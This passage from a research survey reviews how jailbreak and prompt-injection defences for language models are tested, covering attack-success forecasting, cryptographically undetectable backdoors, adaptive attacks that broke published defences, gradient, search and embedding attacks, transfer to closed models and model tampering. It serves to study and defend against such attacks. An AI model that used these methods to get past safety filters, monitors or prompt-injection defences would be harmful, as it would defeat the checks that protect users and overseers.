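Learning can also make an attacker less varied. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs in which an attacker model trained on its own results. By the twelfth round, its attacks on any one harmful behaviour had lost 37% to 39% of their spread, although some of the drop came from changes in length. The attacks also relied more on hypothetical scenarios and succeeded more often than at the start. With an attacker like this, a Good–Turing estimate could fall towards zero because the attacker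 had stopped exploring and kept producing prompts similar to its earlier ones.

### The rising cost of new discoveries

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, studied what testers gain from more computing power by fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs again. But finding each additional *new* bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines by some factor, such as two.

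This happens because a fuzzer finds the easy bugs first. Suppose a program has three bugs, which random inputs hit about once in a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand tries. Each bug takes about ten times as many tries to find as the one before. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times, which ignores the work of coordinating them, so real machines would take longer.

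If jailbreaks follow the same law, a defender who has fuzzed a system heavily and fixed the jailbreaks found has some protection against an attacker with the same fuzzer and a similar budget. The law doesn't imply such protection against a different fuzzer, which may easily produce jailbreaks that the first would almost never produce. Once a fuzzer is known to be able to find a jailbreak, finding it again faster takes comparatively little extra compute.

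Nobody appears to have tested the law on jailbreaks or published a Good–Turing estimate for them. The nearest work deals with other problems. *SENECA* (2026) estimates unseen possibilities to detect when a language model answers ordinary questions incorrectly. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that new kinds of language-model failure appear more and more slowly as testers collect examples, but notes that nobody has yet tested this directly by counting the kinds found in samples of increasing size.

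The main difficulty is probably deciding what counts as a species. If each distinct wording is a species, 1,000 differently worded jailbreak prompts contain 1,000 species that appear once each, and the estimate is 100%. If the species are ten broad strategies, such as role-play, and each appears about 100 times, the estimate for the same prompts is zero. Code paths give software testers a natural level between these extremes, but activation patterns do not obviously provide one for language models. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, almost every added prompt produced a new pattern of top neurons.

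### Forecasting from small samples

Another approach is to measure how close the failed attempts came to working. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a prompt that is refused once may get an answer on the thousandth try, and two prompts that each failed once may have very different chances of success.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, exploited this randomness with a simple attack that makes *N* random variations of a harmful request and succeeds if any of them works. They found that the share of requests unlocked, the ASR, roughly followed a power law:

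−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to the data. For example, if 10 variations unlock 10% of requests and 100 unlock 30%, the formula predicts 53% at 1,000 and 72% at 10,000. Hughes and colleagues used such curves to forecast results using only a tenth of the samples. They also saw signs that the curve bent for some models, including GPT-4o, and that false positives from their judge were affecting the fit.

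For a single request with a fixed chance of success on each try, the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than the power law seen in the results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the slower curve can arise from averaging over many requests, since the easy ones succeed after a few tries and the hardest take a great many. The forecast therefore depends on how many very hard requests there are, which is hardest to estimate from a small sample.

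Two papers from 2026 model this spread. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the requests' success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* attempts each is then proportional to *N*^(−α), where α describes how many requests are very hard. With α = 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut that share by a factor of about 3.2.

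Biroli argues that no fixed power law holds. In Biroli's model, each request has its own level of resistance, which each random variation raises or lowers, so the exponent rises slowly as *N* grows. Biroli fitted the model to 100 variations of each of 400 harmful requests and predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 variations. On two Qwen models, the predictions were wrong by a factor of at most 1.23. The Beta method was wrong by a factor of 1.3 to 2 and a simple power law by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the Qwen model and the judge.

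These errors are small for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the extrapolation only predicts what a judge would decide. One judge flagged 4.4% of the replies and another flagged 0.3%, and human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags. The models had at most nine billion parameters. Most experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do, but a check with altered characters, which any user could type, gave similar results. Biroli's model does not cover attacks that revise a prompt in response to earlier replies.

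In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address a problem closer to the one a developer faces before release: if 1,000 test prompts look safe, how bad will the worst of 100,000 be? They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it contains the harmful content. They then plot the ten highest values on a suitable logarithmic scale and extend the line.

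Suppose that the worst prompt in a typical hundred succeeds once in a million replies, and the worst in a thousand succeeds once in ten thousand. The power of ten has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 replies, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who sampled each of the thousand prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

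Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models, two of them without safety training, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too optimistic 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

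The tester's level of access makes a large practical difference. To measure a one-in-a-million chance from replies alone, a tester would need millions of replies to the same prompt. Jones and colleagues mostly used grey-box access, calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities in a single pass through the model. They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that used only replies, 100 to 500 per prompt. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the test excluded substances for which any of the first 100 prompts worked at least half the time.

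All these forecasts depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues accept that real adversaries may adapt, but did not test what happens when adversaries do. The forecasts are more informative than the rule of three about a growing number of similar prompts, but no more reliable against a new kind of attack.

### What cryptography rules out

Statistical methods don't rule out a better test, but some results in theoretical computer science show that, for certain systems, no practical test can do better.

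*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that pays an outside trainer to build a classifier. A dishonest trainer wants to plant a backdoor, a secret way of altering an input so that the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer chooses. The paper's first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that checks each input for a hidden valid signature and changes the answer if there is one. Otherwise, the classifier behaves as before.

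A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Digital signatures rely on the assumption that nobody can do this in a practical amount of time. Under that assumption, no feasible number of queries will expose the backdoor, whether the tester chooses them at random or adapts them to earlier answers. This construction works for any machine learning model. Someone who could inspect the network might still notice the part that checks signatures.

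Their second construction also withstands inspection, but it applies only to particular learning methods that use random features. These methods generate part of the network at random and train only the rest. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester with the architecture, weights and training data still cannot feasibly distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

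The two constructions rule out a general procedure that could certify any model as free of backdoors from queries alone, or in some cases from complete access. They do not show that ordinary jailbreaks are as well hidden as these backdoors. Both constructions require a malicious trainer, while the jailbreaks in the previous section were accidental weaknesses that fuzzers found in a few dozen queries or fewer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through corrupted training data are not cryptographic backdoors of this kind.

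In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues study a more familiar arrangement, in which separate filters check a model's prompts and replies. They show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are settings in which no efficient filter works. In the result for prompts, an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not, so the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

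This is also a worst-case result. It shows that such models and prompts exist, not that attackers can easily build them for a given product, and a filter as powerful as the model would not face the same obstacle. The result also covers only filters with black-box access, which cannot see inside the model they protect. It does not cover monitors that read the model's activations, because the model may already have begun to solve the puzzle by the time they act.

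## Published defences attacked again by stronger opponents

When a paper reports that attacks on its defence almost never succeed, the defence may be strong or the attacks may have been weak. Researchers can find out which by testing the same defence against a stronger attacker. Most defences retested this way lost nearly all the robustness their creators had measured. Explaining the loss is harder, because a stronger attacker may have more access, attempts or skill, or an attack designed for that defence.

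### The lesson of hidden gradients

Researchers attacked published defences for image classifiers again before they did the same to jailbreak defences. A small change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and attackers use gradients to work out which pixels to change. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defences looked robust only because they hid, or "obfuscated", the gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before the classifier processes the picture. A tiny change then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives a standard attack no direction to follow. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by leaving out the rounding when calculating gradients.

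White-box access does not help a tester who uses it only to run a standard attack that the defence has disabled. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argued that tests of a defence need an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Papers on language models, such as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, still cite this rule, but Nasr and colleagues think most of the field forgot it. They found that researchers usually tested language-model defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with generic search algorithms and little computing power.

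### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations reported new attacks on twelve published defences. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, but many of the same attack methods work for both.

The team allowed for three levels of access: white-box, black-box with token scores, and black-box with the final output alone. Their attacks all repeat the same cycle of proposing candidates, scoring them, keeping the best and updating the method. They fall into four families:

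- Gradient attacks change a prompt token by token, using gradients to choose the changes. The team used the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding it for success. The attacker had five tries per session, with feedback after each, and 32 sessions for each target. It also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
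- Search keeps a pool of promising attacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries per task.
- Human attackers took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. RPO adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent harmful answers. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time, and attacks using gradients succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on adversarial examples, succeeded 100% of the time. The results for both defences come from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

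The results for prompt injection were similar. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions apart from data, failed in every case tested. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents that use tools such as email. The search attack raised that to 96%. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a dummy task and checks whether the model still repeats the key. It had reported almost no missed attacks, but the new attacker got past the check and switched the model to a different task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy.

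For the other seven defences, the team ran AgentDojo's own fixed attack and their search attack on the same models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
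| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a tester who relied on it could not have seen whether any of these defences helped. GPT-5 Mini also resisted the search better than Gemini did. Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger budget would close this gap, but they did not test it.

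PIGuard did best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard on, compared with 74% without it. Some of the robustness may therefore come from blocking harmless text.

A later paper on prompt injection, *AutoPI* (2026), cites similar results from another study, in which white-box adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight agent defences.

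### The contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, and they beat all 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five of the defences. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

The search attack ran on 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on every one. That comparison favours the humans, because many people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Three contestants tried all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

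The contest also gives some idea of difficulty, because most individual submissions failed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. MELON seems to have made attacks much harder in that challenge without stopping them. The pattern was reversed for Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 28.8% of submissions succeeded without it and 43.7% with it. Neither comparison is precise, because the contest did not control who attempted which challenge or how much practice they had.

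### What the choice of attacks leaves open

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to beat it. This is a sensible way to show that a defence fails, but it cannot rank the defences or the attacks, and the team warn against comparing their figures across defences. The results are also weak evidence about defences in general. The team left out systems that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on such systems would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

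The choice of attacks also confounds access with effort. The reinforcement-learning attack on RPO used a score that included the probability the model assigned to the desired harmful text. A customer who sees only replies cannot calculate this, so the attack is not a text-only counterpart to the gradient attack. The attack on Circuit Breakers used the same signal, so the study contains no text-only attack on a jailbreak defence. The searches against detectors used the detector's confidence score, which makes them grey-box attacks, like those on RPO and Circuit Breakers.

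The near-tie on RPO therefore shows that an attacker with token probabilities didn't need gradients, but not that replies alone would have been enough. The contest is better evidence of what attackers with little access can do, although it covered only prompt injection and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning.

One comparison isolates the effect of outside-the-box access, in this case information about the defence. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had the MELON paper and its implementation. The extra information added 19 percentage points, so most of the success needed only persistence.

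### Separating access from effort

Circuit Breakers' creators, like the original testers of the image classifiers, had enough access to the model but used too weak an attack. They attacked the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token inside the model, which requires white-box access. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to that attack and succeeded 100% of the time on both released models.

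A newer experiment used both kinds of attacker. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a defence against prompt injection that limits how much parts of the model attend to untrusted text. They tested it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with the same 100 malicious goals for every attack.

| Attack | Access to the model | No defence | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
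| Fixed injections | None needed | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning (best of four) | Outputs only | 97% | 10% |
| Existing gradient attack | White-box | 31% | 2% |
| Gradient attack redesigned to beat the defence | White-box | 95% | 90% |

White-box access barely changed the best result on the undefended model, but raised it from 10% to 90% on the defended one. A likely reason is that the text-only attacker learns from its successes. When Shilov and colleagues trained an attacker directly against their defence, only about 3% of its training attempts worked, which gave it little to learn from. GPTFuzzer has the same problem when a defence blocks all its attempts. With gradients, an attacker can tell which changes would help even when every attempt fails.

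Access alone was not enough. The existing gradient attack had the same access and computing budget as the redesigned one but succeeded only 2% of the time. An AI model had produced the redesigned attack by rewriting the code over 50 rounds to beat the defence. The redesigned attack was also far better against the undefended model, so much of the improvement came from a better algorithm that would have helped against any target. The text-only attack was not redesigned in this way, and the team didn't match its computing budget to the gradient attacks' budget. The gap between 10% and 90% therefore reflects differences in both access and effort.

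### Are gradient attacks any good?

Nasr and colleagues say gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. A prompt consists of separate tokens, so it can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image's pixels can, and swapping one token can change the model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. A gradient is therefore a rough guide to what a swap will do.

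*AnchorRep* (2026) tested the defence it proposes on five models, using the white-box attack GCG and two text-only attacks, PAIR and TAP. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model rewrites the prompt after reading the target's replies. The better of the two text-only attacks beat GCG on every defended model. The difference was largest on Llama 3, where GCG succeeded on 2% of prompts and TAP on 42%. Without the defence, GCG also succeeded on only 2% of prompts on Llama 3, while TAP succeeded on 50%, so a white-box tester who ran only GCG would have judged the unprotected model nearly unbreakable.

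Better algorithms have since made gradient attacks stronger. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents more than 30 existing attack methods and had them write new ones, each tested with a fixed amount of computing power. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The best existing method got 48% of a set of dangerous requests past it, and the best new method got 80%. Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning old ideas, so earlier gradient attacks had been weak partly because nobody had put enough work into them.

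Attacking large models this way still takes a lot of compute. When Shilov and colleagues moved from GPT-OSS-20B to Llama 3.3 70B, they gave each attack 50 times as much compute, which limited them to 20 test cases. Their best gradient attack on the undefended model succeeded in 12 of them.

### One defence, many attackers

Meta-SecAlign has probably faced more kinds of attacker than any other defence here, and its creators accept that it was broken. Two of them, Chen and Wagner, later co-wrote *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a replacement and includes a new run of Nasr's search attack. Another co-author of that paper, Sitawarin, had helped to create StruQ and then ran the search attacks for Nasr and colleagues.

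| Attack on Meta-SecAlign | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack, as its creators reported | None needed | 2% |
| Search, up to 800 queries (Nasr and colleagues) | Outputs | 96% |
| The same attack, run again (Chen, Peng and colleagues) | Outputs | 78.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (Shilov and colleagues) | Outputs | 82% |
| Best earlier gradient method (*Claudini*) | White-box | 82% |
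| Gradient method written by an AI agent (*Claudini*) | White-box | 100% |
| Redesigned gradient attack, 20 cases (Shilov and colleagues) | White-box | 30% |

The tests used different tasks, so small differences between their results mean little. For example, the two *Claudini* figures come from forcing the model to print a single word, which is probably easier than making an agent take a particular action. The large jump is between the fixed attack and the adaptive attacks. White-box attacks did not consistently beat those that used only outputs. An outsider would not have needed the weights to break Meta-SecAlign, but might have needed them to break Heads of Security.

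However, a test described as "adaptive" can still be weak. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign against six black-box adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. On average, the attacks succeeded 5% of the time on one small model and 12.5% on another. The smaller models may explain some of the difference from 96%. Averaging also gives a lower figure than the most successful of the six attacks, which is the one a real attacker would use.

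### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

Several researchers object that real attackers have limited resources. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that rate limits and account bans make unlimited queries unrealistic. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) makes the economic argument that an attacker will use a weakness only if the result is worth the cost, and that a defender can therefore succeed by making attacks expensive.

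Nasr and colleagues anticipated the objection. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a system works and has plenty of computing power, so that the test measures the defence rather than the tester's limits. A defence may still rely on attacks needing a lot of computation, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than current technology can provide, and a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day does not offer that protection.

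Their own results give a more practical answer, because the successful searches were short. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence and 14 with Spotlighting. Meta-SecAlign raised the median to 37, from 14 for the Llama model it was built on. The highest median for any pairing of model and defence was 110. These figures exclude the tasks on which the search failed and the work of the models that wrote and graded the attacks. Even so, the attacker needed at most a few dozen extra queries against most of these defences. A company that bans accounts quickly might stop some of these attacks, but much of that protection would come from the bans.

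He and colleagues compared eleven jailbreak attacks that use only prompts and replies, giving each the same number of queries to the target model. The ranking depended on the number of queries. Within five queries, TAP got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with 60.5% of requests, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a prompt. Within 100 queries, Best-of-N reached 96% and TAP 91.5%. A set of eight fixed templates averaged 90.7% across five models and did better than six of the seven attacks that used a language model to search for prompts.

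The models were still vulnerable when the attack budget was limited. He and colleagues built a new attack from the parts that used the fewest queries, and it unlocked 85% of requests on GPT-5 within 20 queries. They tested models without added defences, so their results don't contradict the claim that a defence could force attackers to use many queries.

Queries are an imperfect measure of effort, because one step of a gradient attack can take over a hundred times as much computation as one prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore counted the arithmetic operations each attack used, including those of any helper model and the judge. They compared GCG, which needs the model's weights, with PAIR and a set of handwritten templates on ten small open models. Getting Qwen2.5-7B to comply with half the HarmBench requests took about 400 trillion operations per request with GCG, 39 trillion with PAIR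 and 23 trillion with the templates, so even an attacker who had the weights would have had little reason to use GCG.

The type of attack can even reverse the verdict on a defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B before and after extra safety training:

| Attack | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (replies only) | 98% | 75% |
| Handwritten templates (replies only) | 86% | 83% |
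| GCG (white-box) | 36% | 67% |

Testers with only text access would conclude that the training helped, a little or a lot, but testers using GCG would conclude that it did harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used prompts in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings GCG produces.

The low GCG scores should be treated with caution because the tests stopped the attack after ten steps, or 1,280 trials. GCG's original settings use 500 steps with 512 trial prompts in each, or about 256,000 trials. The study also didn't adapt any of the attacks to a particular defence, so it measures the effort required for standard attacks but not for tailored ones.

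### Newer attackers and defences that have held

Skilled people were the strongest attackers in 2025, but that may be changing. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks from a public human contest succeed less than 1% of the time when reused on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when they built an attacker from groups of AI agents that share notes and look at each other's best attempts, it found working attacks on even the most robust models they tried. Attacks on every model succeeded more often as the attacking agents became more capable.

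The agents received a score for how close each attempt came, but no gradients. They always tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, because a model fooled by an injection may still refuse a harmful action. The results do not cover Google's full defences, since the team switched off the protections outside the Gemini models.

Kurakin and colleagues also say that researchers who build strong attackers seldom release them, for fear of misuse, so others can't run them on the next model. The one adaptive attacker that Kurakin's team could reproduce from public code had a very low success rate, even on older models.

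A few defences have survived tougher tests. *SecPO* replaces Meta-SecAlign with a defence that trains the model on attacks that a search optimises against it during training, as Nasr and colleagues had recommended. The same search attack succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the replacement. The threat model excludes attackers who have the weights.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tests a defence for a model that reads images as well as text. The defence removes a pattern linked to jailbreaks from the model's activations. It cut the success rate of an image-based attack from 79% to 12%, and an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, who tailored the attack to it, raised that only to 14%. In both papers the people who built the defence also ran the attacks, which was true of many of the defences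 that were later broken.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine arrangements of defences against an AI attacker, which spent hundreds of rounds trying to make models reveal secrets hidden in their instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This success may not carry over to jailbreaks, because a program can check for a known secret much more easily than for harmful help, which has no fixed wording.

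## What access to weights and activations adds

Two prompts can get the same refusal even though one of them nearly worked. A tester who sees only the replies can't tell which one it was, but a tester with the weights can calculate how likely a harmful answer was and which change to the prompt would have made it more likely. Some white-box tests also alter or retrain the model. Customers of a hosted model mostly can't do this, so they may be unable to cause the failures that such tests find.

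### What a gradient tells the search

Zou and colleagues introduced the gradient attack GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attack adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. It then adjusts the suffix to make the model more likely to open its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement, such as "Sure, here is". The search measures its progress with a loss, which it tries to make as small as possible:

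loss = −[ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂) + … + ln p(tₖ)]

Here t₁ to tₖ are the tokens of the chosen phrase, and p is the probability the model assigns to each one, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the phrase.

Suppose swapping one token in the suffix raises the probability of the first word from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model still refuses almost every time, so the replies show no progress. But the loss falls by about 6.9, and the search keeps the swap.

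GCG uses the gradient to choose which token swaps to test. A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allow two million single-token swaps. One backward pass through the network roughly estimates the effect of each. GCG then runs the model on a few hundred promising swaps and keeps the best.

The loss seems to matter more than the gradient, and a tester can calculate the loss with only grey-box access to token probabilities. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, tried random swaps and kept those that lowered the loss. With the same suffix length and number of trials, their basic search succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2 and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found much the same for prompt injection.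 On the small model Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded about 25% of the time with gradients and about 33% with random swaps.

The loss is also an imperfect guide, because a model can open with agreement and then refuse. Nurlanov and colleagues therefore saved the strings their search tried and checked a varied selection for harmful replies. Together with a stricter loss, this raised their success rate on Llama 2 from 42% to about 80%. Two other papers show that the loss can mislead a tester who treats it as a measure of robustness. In *AnchorRep*, suffixes that ended with a poor loss worked on other requests 71% of the time, compared with 46% for suffixes with a good loss. *Claudini* found that the older methods fitted their one training request almost perfectly but did worse on new requests than methods that fitted it less closely.

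### Do these attacks still work on closed models?

GCG attracted attention partly because suffixes built on open models also worked on closed ones. If that still holds, an open model can serve as a surrogate for a closed one. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a failure to reproduce the original success rate on GPT-4, and suggests that OpenAI had patched the model.

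In one of the clearest recent tests, Hofer and colleagues used GCG to build prompt injections on Qwen3-4B. They took 20 task pairs on which the attack had worked and tried the same strings on other models.

| Target | Success rate of strings built to work across many tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% |

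The strings worked fairly well on larger models from the same developer but hardly at all on most of the others. Jailbreak suffixes also work less well on newer models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improved on GCG and reached 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix built on Vicuna, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models stayed low. Nurlanov and colleagues attacked several open models at once and reached 83% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22% on GPT-4 Turbo. They could try up to 20 prompts per request, and both target models date from 2023.

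Other kinds of attack transfer better. *JailBound* (2026) optimises a more abstract description of an attack on Qwen2.5-14B and then turns the result into prompts. These prompts worked 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trains a language model to write prompt injections against one frontier model. The trained attacker then succeeded against other models it had not been trained against, including GPT-6-Luna.

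Transfer probably depends on how similarly two models represent text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks transferred more often between models with similar internal representations. Training one model to imitate another increased both the similarity and the transfer. But token strings can depend on very fine details of a model. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes built on one model stopped working altogether on lightly fine-tuned versions of it.

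How well an attack transfers also depends on the model the attacker starts from. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same asymmetry: suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to the less thoroughly aligned Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2.

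Testers of closed models are usually at a disadvantage because the open model they use to develop attacks is often weaker than the target. If those attacks fail on the target, the target may be robust or the open model may have been a poor substitute. Searching for attacks directly on the target removes this ambiguity but requires access to its weights or at least its token probabilities.

### Attacks that no text could carry out

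An attacker with the weights can change a prompt's embeddings directly, in tiny steps, to values that match no token in the vocabulary. Gradients are a much better guide to these small changes than to token swaps.

The Circuit Breakers defence trains a model to divert the internal states that lead to harmful text, so that it produces gibberish instead. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced the defence, tested it against an embedding attack, an attack on deeper activations, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The embedding attack rarely succeeded. This made Schwinn and Geisler suspicious in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), because in other fields an attacker who can change continuous inputs without limit should always win.

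They made three simple changes to the attack. They used an optimiser that was less sensitive to its settings, and they started from a readable instruction instead of a row of x's, which the model had tended to continue. They also sampled 20 replies to each request during the attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B with Circuit Breakers | Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers |
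|---|---|---|
| As originally reported | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The last step gave the attack more chances per request, so not all of the increase came from a better search. Even without that step, more than half the requests got past the defence.

The success of the unlimited embedding attack is only weak evidence against the defence, because the attack also succeeded every time on Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model, so it can't show which model is safer. Schwinn and Geisler recommend using it as a sanity check instead, because an unlimited embedding attack that seldom works is probably faulty.

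The defence later failed against text attacks as well. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaced GCG's fixed phrase with a goal based on how harmful the model's replies were. This raised the success rate against Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers from 2% to 23%. Nasr and colleagues then reached 100% using token probabilities, more than a year after the embedding attack had shown the defence was vulnerable.

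### Can tampering predict prompt attacks?

One successful warning could be luck, but Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Most of their experiments concern unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge of biology that could be misused. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions of the model from each. Adding one version released by another team gave them 65 models.

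The team attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks used prompts: GCG, an older gradient attack called AutoPrompt, a search for likely-looking tokens called BEAST, a version of PAIR, and one handwritten prompt. The other six tampered with the model:

- changing the embeddings
- changing activations in a deeper layer
- pruning, which deleted the 15% of weights that mattered least
- "benign" fine-tuning on Wikipedia text
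- fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) on biology papers
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers

The score was accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test where random guessing scores 25%. The table shows the best version from some of the methods.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
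| Representation rerouting (used in Circuit Breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

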